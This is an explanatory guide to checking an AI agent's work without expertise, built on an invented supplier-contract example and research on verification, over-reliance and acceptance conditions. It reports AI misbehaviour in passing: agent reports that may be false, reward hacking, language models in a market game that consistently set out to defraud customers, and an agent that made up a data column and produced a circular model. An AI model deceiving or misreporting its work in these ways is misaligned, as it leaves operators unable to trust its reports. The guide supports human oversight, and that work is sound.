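# Checking whether an AI agent did what it was told when you lack the expertise to judge its work

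## The problem of checking work you could not have done yourself

An AI agent is a system, usually built on a large language model, that carries out multi-step tasks using tools such as files, e-mail, a browser or a database. A chatbot can draft a letter, but an agent can also look up the recipient and send it. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) defines delegation to an agent as transferring authority to carry out a task on the user's behalf, and adds that users also give the agent considerable authority over how to do it.

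In 16.8% of workplace ChatGPT use, people take on work outside their own occupation, according to an OpenAI analysis cited in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, 2026). A designer can now produce a statistical model, and a company without a lawyer can produce legal correspondence. The work comes back looking finished, and someone has to decide whether to accept it even though nobody on staff could have done it.

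### The contract example

This example and its figures are invented. A firm without a lawyer keeps 400 supplier contracts in a shared folder. Some renew automatically for another term, with another term's fees, unless one side gives notice by a certain date. The firm gives an AI agent access to the folder and a company mailbox, along with the names of the suppliers it no longer needs. It tells the agent to review every contract, list those that renew automatically, and send termination notices for the listed contracts that the firm wants to end. Some hours later the agent reports, "all 400 reviewed, 62 renew automatically, 18 notices sent".

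The *operator* is the firm, or the employee who must accept or reject the work on its behalf. The *result* is whatever the agent delivers or changes, in this case the list of 62 contracts and the 18 messages sent to suppliers. The *report* is the agent's own account of what it did, here a single line. The *run record* is a log, kept by software and not written by the agent, of the agent's tool calls and what each returned. It shows which file the agent opened and what text came back, and which message it sent and to which address.

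An agent's report is easy to confuse with the run record because both describe the same work. But the agent generates the report like any other text, and it can be false. For consumer agents that book, buy and make calls, *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026) therefore calls for tests with "consequences read from the world rather than from the agent's own account".

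If the firm finds errors next week, it can still correct the list of 62, but it cannot unsend the 18 notices. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) say that irreversible tasks, such as sending an external e-mail, making a financial trade or deleting a database, need tighter limits on authority than drafting an e-mail does.

### Three questions inside "did it do what I asked?"

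An operator who asks whether the agent did what it was told is asking several questions, which take very different amounts of knowledge to answer.

Without knowing any contract law, the operator can check whether the agent took the steps it reports. If the agent reports that it reviewed 400 contracts and sent 18 messages, the operator can use the run record to count the different contract files it opened and the messages it sent. If the agent opened fewer than 400 files, the report is false. Even if the counts match, they don't prove that the agent reviewed every contract, because a call that opened a file proves only that the text reached the agent. The agent may still have failed to take account of a clause on page 14.

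*Does the result meet the instruction as written?* The operator can answer much of this question because they wrote the instruction and know what it was for. Anyone at the firm can compare the 18 recipients with the names of the unwanted suppliers. Checking whether a contract "renews automatically" requires reading a clause, and many such clauses are plain enough. But some contracts don't mention renewal and refer to separate general terms that contain the renewal clause, and others extend the term only under conditions that a layperson will misread. The operator therefore needs expertise for some contracts, and cannot always tell which ones.

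*Is the result sound by the standards of the field?* A lawyer reading one of the 18 notices would ask whether the sender had authority to bind the firm, whether the notice named the right legal entity, whether the notice period was counted from the right day, and whether the contract allows notice by e-mail. These are expert-only questions, meaning questions about the result that only someone trained in the field can answer. In the worst case, every question that matters about the notice is expert-only.

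Answering yes to one of these questions does not answer the others. The agent may have opened every file and misread a tenth of them. It may also have skipped twenty contracts and still delivered a correct list, because none of the twenty happened to renew. In that case, the agent's report of its work is false even though the list is correct, and the operator has reason to distrust its other statements.

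### Credence goods

Buyers had this problem long before they could delegate work to software. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, introduced the term *credence good* for something whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using it. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, compared it with older categories of goods. People know what petrol is like before they buy it, they can inspect clothes in the shop, and they can judge a wine by drinking it. *Credence Goods, Costly Diagnosis, and Subjective Evaluation* (2014) gives medical and legal advice as classic examples of credence goods.

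The car mechanic is the other stock example. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, begin with the everyday advice that if a mechanic says a part needs replacing, you should ask him to put the old one in the trunk. The old part is evidence that he replaced something, but only a customer who can recognise a worn part can use it to judge whether the car needed the replacement. Similarly, a patient who recovers after an operation can't tell whether a cheaper treatment might have worked as well. Chiu and Karni (2020), in *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods*, write that the customer can typically judge afterwards that the service was sufficient to solve the problem, but not that it was necessary.

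There is some evidence that sellers treat uninformed buyers differently. Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite a Swiss finding that the average person was a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than a physician or a member of a physician's family. Doctors differ from their patients in more than medical knowledge, so the gap is not a reliable measure of unnecessary surgery, but it is in the direction the theory predicts.

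Dulleck and Kerschbamer distinguish overcharging (billing for work the seller did not do) from overtreatment (doing more than the case needed) and undertreatment (doing too little). The run record gives the operator evidence of what the agent did, so it guards against the agent's version of overcharging, which is reporting steps that never took place. It does much less against undertreatment, which is probably the larger worry with an agent. For example, an agent might open a long contract and only search it for one keyword.

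Chiu and Karni add that credence goods are troublesome because the same supplier makes the diagnosis and provides the service. The agent in the example also does both. It determines which contracts renew and then writes to suppliers based on that finding, so a mistake in the list ends up in a letter. In one respect, the operator is worse off than the car owner, who can at least tell if the car still does not run. A firm whose notice was ineffective may not find out until the supplier's next invoice arrives.

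Several things change when the expert is an AI agent:

- **Motive.** A mechanic earns money on an unneeded repair. Tomašev and colleagues think that most present-day agents arguably have no hidden agenda, but they point to reward hacking, in which a system exploits loopholes in its training objective and scores well without doing what its designers wanted. Erlei (2025), in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, put language models in the seller's role directly. In his market game a customer has a large or a small problem with equal probability, only the expert knows which, and the expert chooses between a costly treatment that cures both and a cheap one that cures only the small problem. Where language models played both sides and no liability rule applied, not one interaction succeeded, and the models in the expert role consistently intended to defraud the customer. Writing concern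 for others into their objective reduced this. A one-shot game with fixed payoffs is a long way from contract review, but it tells against the assumption that software has no seller's vices.
- **Volume and speed.** The agent gets through 400 contracts in hours. The cost of producing work falls faster than the cost of verifying it, according to *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), so that people can generate more and more that they cannot check.
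- **Uniform fluency.** A person out of their depth often writes a memo that reads that way. An agent's wrong entries read like its right ones. *Automation and Validation*, a short essay by the mathematician John D. Cook, describes AI output as "plausible by construction".
- **A complete log.** This one favours the operator, since no mechanic hands over a film of the repair. The log has to exist in a usable form, however. With the general-purpose agent that *Assistant or Actor* (2026) examined, users could not review a structured log of what the agent had done and why.
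- **No licence or reputation of its own.** Dulleck and Kerschbamer list the institutions that keep human experts in line, among them the physician's oath with its counterpart in law, and warranties. An agent swears no oath and has no licence to lose.

Erlei's results with human players give some indication of how much the missing institutions matter. The human markets became more efficient when experts were liable for solving the customer's problem, but not when customers could verify which treatment they had received. If the same holds for AI agents, a perfect record of the agent's steps would replace only part of what a firm gets from a lawyer who is liable for the advice.

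### Unknown unknowns

Some gaps in the operator's knowledge are more dangerous than others. If the employee knows that a termination notice has a deadline but cannot work out the date, the firm can pay someone for an hour to do it. An *unknown unknown* is more dangerous because it is a kind of error that the operator does not know exists, and so does not look for or ask anyone about.

The agent sent one of the 18 notices to the right supplier three weeks before the deadline, with the right contract number. It used the e-mail address of the supplier's account manager, which it found in old correspondence and which appears in the run record. But a clause near the end of the contract, under the heading "Notices", recognises only notices delivered to the supplier's registered office. The operator checks that the message went out on time and that the supplier is one the firm wants to leave, and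 both checks pass. Whether the notice fails in law depends on the exact wording and on the law that governs the contract, but the operator doesn't think to ask, because people who do not work with contracts do not know that they contain address clauses.

Ma and colleagues gave 20 professionals at a large technology company half an hour with an AI agent to build a model that predicts which employees will leave. The written brief included a note that the data had no column recording who had left. Left to itself, the agent made up that column from the same variables it then used to make predictions. This made the model circular, so its reported accuracy of about 0.90 or more was meaningless. Of the 15 notebooks with a trained model, 11 had this kind of fault. No participant with low data-science expertise noticed that their own model was circular, but two of the experts did. The novices' notebooks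 were still more complete than the experts', and two designers delivered every required part but scored zero on questions about how their model worked.

The study covered 20 people from a single company, who rated their own expertise, so it cannot show how common such misses are, and it is presented as a source of hypotheses. It is useful here for explaining how the misses happen. The accuracy figure reassures a layperson who checks the work, but a figure that high on a problem like this gives a statistician reason to suspect the model.

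### When checking is easier than doing

A common reply, often correct, is that you can check work you could not have done yourself. Jason Wei's essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the example of sudoku. Filling in the grid can take an hour of trial and error, but a child can check a completed grid by confirming that each row, column and box contains every digit once. *LLM's Verification Problem* (2026) puts much computer code and mathematics in the same class, since you can run the code and redo a sum on a calculator.

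Mathematicians have a formal version of the idea. *The P vs NP problem* describes NP as the class of problems whose answers are easy to verify, and P as the class whose answers are easy to find. Most specialists believe that the two classes differ, but nobody has proved it. Even a proof would do little to help the operator, because it would concern only problems whose answers are easy to check.

Plenty of work is no quicker to check than to do. Wei observes that following someone else's data-processing program can take as long as writing one, and that checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing the essay. A legal opinion, a lawyer's written view of how the law applies to a set of facts, is also slow to check. A reader can look up each judgment it cites to check that it exists. It is harder to confirm that the opinion leaves out nothing that would change the answer, such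 as a later ruling or an exception in a statute, because the only way to be confident of that is to do the research again.

The contract list is also easier to check for wrong entries than for omissions. A reviewer can confirm that one of the 62 listed contracts renews automatically by finding and reading one clause, but has to read the other 338 contracts to confirm that the agent missed none.

*From Process to Evidence* (2026) lists a lawyer's options when verifying a tool's output takes a lot of work. She can decline the task, do it without the tool, or use the tool only on parts she can check. She can also verify everything, redoing the work if necessary, or verify what she can, accept the remaining risk and certify the result. The firm in the example has fewer options because it cannot redo the work or do it without the tool unless it hires the expertise it lacks.

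Preparation can make checking faster. Wei's examples are an answer key for a mathematics competition and a good set of test cases for a program, which take effort to create once but make every later check quick. Cook recommends consistency checks but warns that they are necessary but not sufficient. For example, the 62 contracts on the list and the 338 off it add up to 400 whether or not the agent sorted them correctly.

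How hard a result is to check also depends on who is checking. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research*, build this into a definition. Simplified, it reads

V = E[A(s, y*)]

where s is a person's verdict on an output, y* is the correct verdict, A measures how far the two agree, and E is the average over many outputs. On this definition the same list of 62 contracts has a high V for a commercial lawyer and a lower one for the firm that ordered it. The survey evidence that Wang and colleagues cite from programming suggests that the people who gain most from agents tend to be the ones with the low V: less experienced developers report both the largest gains in productivity and the most trouble reviewing what the agent wrote.

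## What people catch when they read an AI system's work

People usually check an agent's work by reading it. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) surveyed people who build agents and analysed the answers about 86 systems in production or being piloted. Of the 31 respondents who answered a question about how their teams evaluate these systems, 74% named human checks, 52% a language model acting as judge, and 42% fixed rules. Respondents could pick several methods. The percentages are rough because so few people answered.

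The human checkers are domain experts, operators or end users. In the 20 deployments that Pan and colleagues studied through interviews, the final decision is often made by someone who knows the work, such as an engineer who decides whether to act on an agent's recommendation. Only 18% of the practitioners surveyed built an agent to reduce the need for expertise from other disciplines. Most of the agents (68%) take ten steps or fewer before a person intervenes, whereas reviewing 400 contracts takes at least 400 file reads. The firm without a lawyer also relies on human checking, but its checker lacks the relevant expertise and the agent's task is much longer than usual.

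Members of the public also report checking. For *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025. Of the 890 who gave usable answers to an open question about checking, 75% said they check at least sometimes. A quarter described comparing the output with other sources. Another 11% said they check when something looks suspicious or contradicts what they already know, and Kelley and colleagues warn that such people may skip checking when the only errors are hard to spot. A reader without expertise knows less about the subject, so fewer errors will contradict what they already know.

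People's checks on AI work can be quite limited. In *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty (2026) analysed 506 accounts in which researchers recalled one programming task they had done with AI. Researchers reported running the code in 53% of the accounts, reading it in 19%, using automated tests in 3% and having another person review it in 2%. Their confidence in their own evaluation was linked to their confidence in the tool and in themselves, and not reliably to the checks they reported. The study did not measure whether the code was correct, but this finding is a reason not to accept a reviewer's confidence as proof of a thorough review.

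### How many errors experts catch

The simplest way to count the errors that readers miss is to plant them. Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) did this in *EduPanel*, using an AI system that scores teaching videos from 1 to 5. Twelve experts with teaching experience first scored 12 videos on ten aspects, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw the AI's scores and reasons, rated how far they agreed with each score, and could revise their own. The researchers had changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points, and 26 planted errors remained after they dropped cases that a viewer could not settle from the video. The experts knew that the AI could be wrong, but not that anyone had changed its scores.

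The experts caught 44% of the planted errors (their catch rate, the share of real errors that a checker flags) and had a false alarm rate (the share of correct items wrongly flagged) of 10%. They caught 29% of the errors when the score was two points off and 55% when it was four points off. They changed their own ratings in only 21% of cases where the AI's score was a planted error and 17% where it was right. Committing to a score beforehand probably protected them from bad advice, but they also didn't take most of the good advice.

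Suppose, in this invented example, that 6 of the 62 contracts on the agent's list don't belong there. A reader with the same rates would flag two or three of the six, and also five or six of the 56 correct entries. Most of the flags would be false, and the reader would miss more than half of the errors. The rates come from teaching videos and could be better or worse for contracts.

One error in the videos was not planted. The narration of a biology video put DNA replication in the wrong phase of cell division, and the AI flagged it. All 12 experts had accepted the explanation as essentially correct when they scored the video alone. Their expertise was in teaching, but catching this error required knowledge of biology, and one commented that they lacked the knowledge to judge the explanation.

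### Novices follow the AI more

Dong and colleagues ran the planted-error test only with experts, so it can't show how much worse a layperson would do. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, compared 47 trained tutors with 48 non-tutors recruited online. Participants judged whether a tutor's praise for a student was effective, using guidelines they had all just studied. Each person judged 20 responses in each of five conditions: without AI, with only the AI's verdict, and with the verdict plus a written explanation, highlighting in the text, or both. The researchers fixed the AI's accuracy at 80%.

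The non-tutors were right more often overall, in 74.7% of their judgements compared with 71.2% for the tutors. But when the AI was wrong, the non-tutors were wrong more often, in 74.4% of cases compared with 66.0%. The tutors scored lower overall because they rejected more good advice, and were wrong in 19.5% of the cases where the AI was right, compared with 13.1% for the non-tutors.

All of these averages include the condition without AI, which hides part of the effect. The items the AI got wrong were hard, since non-tutors working alone got 53.6% of them wrong and tutors 51.6%. Seeing the AI's wrong verdict raised those error rates to 75.5% for non-tutors and 66.0% for tutors.

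The study is better evidence about who follows an AI than about the value of expertise, because without AI the tutors scored 69.6% and the non-tutors 71.4%, a difference that could be due to chance. The gap in accuracy between a lawyer and a layperson reading a termination clause would presumably be larger.

### Why errors get past the reader

One reason is that people mistake fluency for quality, although an agent's wrong entries read as smoothly as its right ones. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews research on AI advice and cites an experiment in which people were more satisfied with a search tool based on a language model even when it led them to less accurate decisions. AI systems used as checkers can also overrate fluent text.

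Over-reliance means accepting an AI's output when it is wrong. Blanchard and colleagues distinguish doubting an answer, checking it, and acting on it, which many studies conflate. An employee can doubt a notice without opening the contract, or open the contract and fail to see the problem. This may be why general warnings have so little effect. In one study they review, medical students who saw the warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes relied on its diagnostic advice about as much as those who did not see it. Descriptions of where a particular system tends to fail worked better, improving error detection in three kinds of task. If warned that the agent overlooks renewal clauses in separate general terms, the employee would know where to look, but somebody with expertise would have to discover that weakness first.

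Forming a view before seeing the AI's answer also helps. O'Brien and colleagues cite experiments in which this reduced over-reliance but took more effort. The employee could read some of the plainer renewal clauses and write down an answer for each before opening the agent's list.

An AI's explanations can make people worse at catching its errors. In the tutoring experiment, written explanations made people more likely to follow the AI both when it was right and when it was wrong. When the verdict came with a written explanation, the error rate on items where the AI was wrong rose from 75.5% to 79.7% for non-tutors and from 66.0% to 75.0% for tutors. The explanations did not significantly improve overall accuracy, and they raised the average time per item from about 6 or 7 seconds to between 10 and 12.

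### Explanations that let the reader check

Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argue that an AI's explanation helps only if it lets the reader check the answer. A language model can produce a plausible explanation for a wrong answer as easily as for a right one. A reader who can't test the explanation can't use it to tell right answers from wrong ones, and it will probably make both more convincing.

Suppose the agent says that a contract renews because "the parties clearly intended a continuing relationship". The employee can only decide whether to believe this. If the agent instead quotes clause 12.3 on page 9, the employee can open the contract and check whether the clause is there and mentions renewal.

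Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 members of the public to judge answers that an AI system had supposedly extracted from three articles about threatened animals. The researchers had replaced about 30% of the answers with plausible false ones. One group could consult the full article, another saw the three passages that best matched the answer's wording, and a third saw only an AI-written explanation. The catch and false alarm rates in the table are approximations calculated from the reported averages.

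| Available to the reader | Answers accepted | Judgements correct | Catch rate | False alarm rate | Seconds per answer |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Full article | 71.5% | 85.7% | 74% | 9% | 46 |
| Three passages | 64.7% | 83.1% | 81% | 16% | 33 |
| AI explanation | 86.5% | 80.8% | 40% | 2% | 25 |

Readers given the passages caught about twice as many errors as readers given the explanation, as you would expect from Fok and Weld's argument. All three groups were about equally confident in their judgements, so the people who missed most of the errors didn't realise they were doing badly.

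This is much less visible in the share of correct judgements, where the differences between the groups were not statistically significant. Most of the answers were right, so someone who accepted nearly everything still scored well. Readers with the passages also rejected more correct answers, so whether passages are better depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. For the firm, rejecting a correct entry means spending a few minutes checking the contract, while accepting a wrong one could lead it to send a notice it cannot take back.

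The explanations in this experiment were also unusually one-sided. Irons and colleagues had instructed the model to justify each answer, right or wrong, although its text sometimes explained why a wrong answer was wrong. Participants were told that a different AI would check the answer. An explanation that gives the case for and against an answer might do less harm, but an agent that defends its own work in its report is closer to the one-sided kind.

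Passages have limits too. An employee can have the right clause on the screen and still misread it, because clauses, unlike the articles, aren't written for the general public. A passage chosen to support one statement also won't show what the agent overlooked. In the earlier example of the notice sent to the wrong address, a passage about renewal would not have led the employee to the clause on where to send notices.

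### When following the AI is the better choice

People can also do worse by trusting their own judgement. In the tutoring experiment, anyone who accepted every verdict would have scored 80%, but neither group averaged that high in any condition. The best average was 76.8%, by non-tutors who saw both highlighting and an explanation.

How much harm over-reliance does depends on how often the AI is wrong. A person's accuracy with AI advice is

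accuracy = p(1 − u) + (1 − p)(1 − o)

where p is the share of cases in which the AI is right, u is the person's error rate when the AI is right, and o is their error rate when it is wrong. For non-tutors who saw only the verdict, u was 0.134 and o was 0.755. With p at 0.8, the formula gives 74.2%, the accuracy that Chen and colleagues measured. The same people scored 71.4% alone, so the advice gained them about three points.

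If u and o stayed the same while the AI got worse, the gain would disappear when the AI's accuracy fell to about 76%, and below that the non-tutors would do better without it. This calculation is rough, because people might notice that the AI was worse and follow it less, but it does show how the same habit can help people with one system and harm them with another.

The firm doesn't know p for its agent. It also can't soundly judge expert-only questions itself, so its real alternative to following the agent is to ask someone who knows. And an average counts all mistakes equally, but the firm may care much more about one bad notice than about several wrong entries on the list.

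### What a non-expert can find by reading

Non-experts are best at checking things they can compare without training. Irons and colleagues found some support for this when they split their results by type of answer. For short facts, such as where a study took place, accuracy was similar regardless of what participants could consult. For lists and summaries, accuracy was lower overall, and participants with the full article did better than those with the AI explanation. The analysis was exploratory and covered only three articles, so it is limited evidence for a general rule.

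The employee can start by checking the work against the instruction for omissions. Anyone can go through the names of the unwanted suppliers and look for one that has a contract among the 62 listed as renewing but received no notice. This check won't find a renewing contract that the agent left off the list.

Readers without expertise can also catch internal contradictions. The list might show a contract renewing in March while the notice shows it ending for good in June. The reader can see that both can't be right without knowing which one is, and can hold that contract back for a closer look.

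Checking names and dates takes more patience, because the employee has to open each contract next to its notice and compare the supplier's name, the contract number and the end date. An interface that shows the relevant text from the run record beside each entry would make this faster. Checking 18 notices might take an afternoon, and the employee can catch a notice that names the wrong supplier or a date copied from another contract. They won't notice that the notice period runs from the day the supplier receives the letter unless they already know to look for that.

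## Before the work starts: setting conditions that a non-expert can check

An operator who waits until the agent has finished can check only what is available by then. There is no run record unless someone switched on logging, and if nobody asked for the clause behind each answer, the firm gets 62 contract names and has to find the clauses itself.

Without a standard fixed in advance, people also tend to accept work that looks finished. Microsoft's *Only believe what you can validate* (2026) describes a meeting about an agent that had documented an old program in five minutes. The customer's staff skimmed the first 10 to 20 lines of more than 2,500 words, found them correct and said the document looked good. Those lines were weak evidence about the rest, because the parts that are easy to check are usually easy for a model to get right.

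Tomašev and colleagues propose delegating a task only if someone can verify its outcome precisely, a strict rule they call contract-first decomposition. If a part is too subjective, costly or complex to verify, the operator keeps splitting it until each piece matches an available check. The rule is an untested design proposal, and some pieces of professional work never become simple enough to check this way. But trying to follow it shows the operator which pieces those are before the agent starts.

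### Having the agent restate the instruction

The firm's instruction doesn't specify whether a contract that runs until someone ends it counts as renewing automatically, or what to do when the deadline for notice has already passed. A new employee would probably ask. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) reports that language models often commit to one reading of an unclear request and give a confident wrong answer. Prompting them to ask didn't solve this, because they then asked about every request or asked questions too vague to get the missing information.

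Agents that do ask questions may ask them late. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) gave three models unclear office tasks and a tool for asking the user questions, with 100 sessions per model. GPT-5.2 asked at least once in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, the first question came 43% of the way through the work for GPT-5.2 and 50% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. By then, an agent with access to email could have sent several notices. Newer models have replaced all three and may do better.

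The operator can avoid depending on the agent's questions by requiring a written restatement before the agent gets access to the mailbox. It should set out what the agent will do, what it is assuming and what it will leave alone. Wang and colleagues express the agreement between a person and an agent about a task as

G = sim(z_H, z_C)

where z_H is the task the person has in mind, z_C is the agent's version of it, and sim measures how alike they are. A restatement puts z_C into words while a mismatch still costs nothing.

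The firm should identify its unwanted suppliers by contract number, especially if two of them have similar names. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested agents on 69 families of computer-operations tasks and varied how clear the instructions were. Agents acted on the wrong system mainly because the instructions were ambiguous about which one the user meant.

The employee can correct a bad assumption about which suppliers to drop but may not recognise one about contract law, so assumptions about the law have to go on a list of questions for an expert. The agent may also fail to follow its own restatement. *Who Holds the Pen?* (2026) describes agents that understood the required order of steps and still carried them out incorrectly.

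### Splitting the task into claims

In the invented contract example, the agent reports "all 400 reviewed, 62 renew automatically, 18 notices sent". Each notice depends on five claims: the contract renews, the notice is in time, the address is right, the message went out, and it has legal effect. The employee can check in a minute that the message went out but cannot check its legal effect, so a single verdict on the notices would hide that difference.

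In an example from *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026), a user asks an agent to track February spending and update a report on a house fund, and the agent replies that it has done so. The record of its work contains 51 events, and the checklist for the task has 30 items. One item requires the savings goal stored at the end to be $20,000. Another requires the Amazon total in the report to match the account data. A third requires the agent to have consulted the bank account before it reported the total, which only the record of its steps can show.

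### A ranking of what could settle a claim

*Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., August 2026), a survey of AI systems that do scientific research, ranks the available checks in eight tiers.

| Tier | Verification signal | Example |
|---|---|---|
| I | Formal proof checker, a program that accepts a proof only if every step is valid | Theorem proving |
| II | Tests that run the work, or scores for its individual steps | Coding agents |
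| III | Physical measurement or a simulator | Automated laboratories |
| IV | Citations and other links to a source | Literature research |
| V | A substitute measure, such as a score from a trained model | Automated research loops |
| VI | Human expert judgement | People working with AI |
| VII | Weak signals, such as agreement between agents, or logs | Systems of several agents |
| VIII | The model's own judgement | A language model as judge |

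Two criteria determine the order of the checks: whether passing a check means the claim is true, and how hard it is for a system to pass without being right. The order is based on argument, not on measured error rates.

Expert judgement ranks sixth because an agent can mislead a human expert. That is no reason for the firm to prefer a program to a lawyer, since no program it could run would establish whether a notice is valid. Logs also rank low, but a run record is still good evidence that a message went out, though not that sending it was the right decision.

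The tiers apply to individual claims, so one agent's work can fall into several of them. Ding and colleagues give the example of an agent that schedules telescope observations. Later observations confirm or refute its choice of where to look, but nothing checks its interpretation of what the telescope recorded. They warn that the well-checked claim makes the unchecked one beside it seem more credible. Similarly, proof that all 18 messages went out on time could make the firm too confident that the messages ended the contracts.

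### Four classes for an ordinary organisation

Few firms have a proof checker or an automated laboratory. For most, four classes are enough.

| Class | What settles the claim | Contract example | Nearest tiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settled by a program | A count, comparison or calculation | The agent opened 400 different contract files | I and II |
| Traceable to a source | A passage that a person can open and read | Clause 12.3 extends the contract by a year | IV |
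| Visible later in the world | An event outside the agent's control | The supplier confirms that the contract is ending | III |
| Expert-only | The judgement of someone trained in the field | The notice is legally valid | VI |

This classification excludes a trained model's score, agreement between agents, and a model's opinion of its own work. These signals can help you decide where to look, but they don't establish whether a condition was met.

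Tracing a claim to its source has limits, because an AI agent can quote a source accurately and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that people can check documented knowledge against a source but have nothing to check an AI system's judgement against. They cite a study in which specialist legal AI tools hallucinated (produced plausible but false content) in 17–34% of queries, even though the tools retrieved documents. Somebody therefore has to open the cited source before the citation is useful.

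Events often reveal a failure too late. By the time an invoice shows that a notice failed, the contract has renewed. The firm can get evidence earlier by sending notices well before the deadline and asking each supplier to confirm the end date in writing. If a supplier doesn't reply, the firm still doesn't know whether the notice worked. A clear confirmation makes a later dispute less likely, even if a lawyer would have found a fault in the notice.

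A non-expert can also put a claim in the wrong class. For example, "The notice period is 90 days" looks traceable, but it may matter whether the days run from sending or from receipt. For law, *PRBench* (2025), a collection of expert-written criteria for judging AI answers, separates whether a statement of the law is applicable, correct and complete from what the law requires on the given facts. The operator should treat a claim that depends on either question as expert-only.

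### Writing the acceptance conditions

An acceptance condition is a statement, fixed before the work starts, that must be true for the operator to accept the work. The firm cannot require that 62 contracts renew, because it doesn't yet know the number. It does know that it has 400 contracts and which suppliers it wants to leave. For this invented case, it could write five conditions without a lawyer:

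| Condition | Evidence required | Class |
|---|---|---|
| The agent opened all 400 contract files and received their full text. | Run record | Program |
| The result lists every contract once, as renewing or not, with the clause that supports the answer. | Quoted words, file name and page | Program for the count, source for the meaning |
| Every unwanted supplier with a renewing contract gets one notice for that contract, and nobody else gets one. | Sent messages and the firm's own list | Program |
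| Each notice goes out before the last day for giving notice. | End date, notice period, calculation and time of sending | Source and program |
| Each supplier confirms the end date in writing within two weeks. | The supplier's reply | Visible later |

The agent also has to quote a clause for the contracts that don't renew. Otherwise it could leave a contract off the list without giving a reason, and the employee would have nothing to check. The last condition is partly outside the agent's control. A missing reply for a contract doesn't prove that the agent made a mistake, but the firm shouldn't treat that contract as ended.

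*Veritas* (2026) gives rules for programs that check agents' work, and these rules also suit conditions written in plain English. A condition should describe something observable that the task requires, and it should pass any correct result, however the agent reached it. "The notice contains the words 'hereby terminate'" would fail a good letter with other wording, while "The notices look professional" would pass a well-written letter addressed to the wrong company.

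The operator should also decide what happens when evidence is missing. In *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, an item counts as unmet unless verified evidence supports it. *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* applies a similar standard to e-mail, where a message does not count as delivered if the platform held it, refused it or answered with an error.

The agent can help draft the conditions, but the user should make the final decision on them. Wang and colleagues point out that, when an AI system writes both the code and the tests, the tests are no longer independent evidence, and the user has to check whether they capture what was wanted. An agent that misunderstands renewal could make the same mistake in both the list of contracts and the conditions for accepting it.

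Even if the work meets all five conditions, only an expert can judge whether each notice is legally valid and whether the quoted clause still applies or a later amendment has replaced it. *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* states plainly, for each task, what the automatic checks cannot settle. The firm should likewise write these legal questions beneath its conditions, so that nobody later mistakes five passes for a legal opinion.

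### Arranging the evidence

The agent should attach the clause, page and date calculation to each entry as it works. If the operator asks for reasons afterwards, the agent may produce a plausible explanation that played no part in the original answer.

The firm also needs to arrange the run record, a log that the agent must not be able to edit. Tomašev and colleagues recommend agreeing on monitoring before the work starts, including who may inspect which data, since a full log can contain private information. The firm's log would hold the text of 400 confidential contracts. A trial with three contracts and a message to the firm's own address would show whether the log captures file names, returned text, recipients and delivery errors.

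Even developers often fail to preserve this kind of evidence. Of the 24 research systems that Ding and colleagues examined, 83% had public code, but only 38% had public execution traces or the random seeds (starting values for random choices) needed to reproduce a run.

### Finding out what usually goes wrong

Everything so far depends on the employee knowing what to ask. The notice sent to an account manager instead of the registered office could meet every condition except the supplier's confirmation, because nobody at the firm knew to check the address against the contract.

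Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2024), in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, studied how expertise changes the criteria people set for AI answers. Five dietitians, five mathematics teachers and ten lay people who had used such services wrote criteria, first from the task alone and then after reading three answers. The dietitians wrote an average of 1.2 criteria about diet safety before seeing the answers and 2.0 afterwards. The five lay participants in nutrition wrote none at either stage. They asked for clear layout, plain language and affordable food, which are reasonable requests, but an answer could meet them all and still recommend a harmful diet.

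The sample was small, and the study didn't test whether the experts' criteria led to better judgements of the answers. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) cites a benchmark in which replacing AI-written criteria with expert ones made AI judges about 27% more accurate.

The firm can therefore pay a lawyer once to write a checklist for this type of contract. Szymanski and colleagues recommend asking experts before they see any output, so that the output doesn't narrow their standards. The lawyer's list might include "find the clause on notices, and compare the address and method of delivery with those the agent used". This sixth acceptance condition turns part of a question only an expert could answer into one the employee can trace to a source. The checklist should state which contracts and which country's law it covers, or someone will eventually apply it where it doesn't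 fit.

Published guidance and real examples of professional work can supply some of the same knowledge. *FinProBench* (2026) compared two ways of generating criteria for 27 specialised roles that depend on regulatory formats, formal methods or an institution's own documents. Criteria drawn from real work products covered 99.1% of the standards found in a separate set of similar documents, while criteria generated from the task description alone covered 78.0%. The firm would do better to start from a professional body's guidance or an annotated model notice than to simply ask for a checklist.

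Asking an AI system what usually goes wrong is cheaper and can also help. In *The Coverage Selection Gap* (2026), AI-generated candidate criteria included an average of 87.6% of the criteria that senior professionals had written for four due-diligence tasks. *FinAutoRubric* (2026) used a stricter test in finance, counting a match only if the generated criterion also contained the value the expert expected. It matched between 40.7% and 80.8% of expert criteria, depending on the benchmark.

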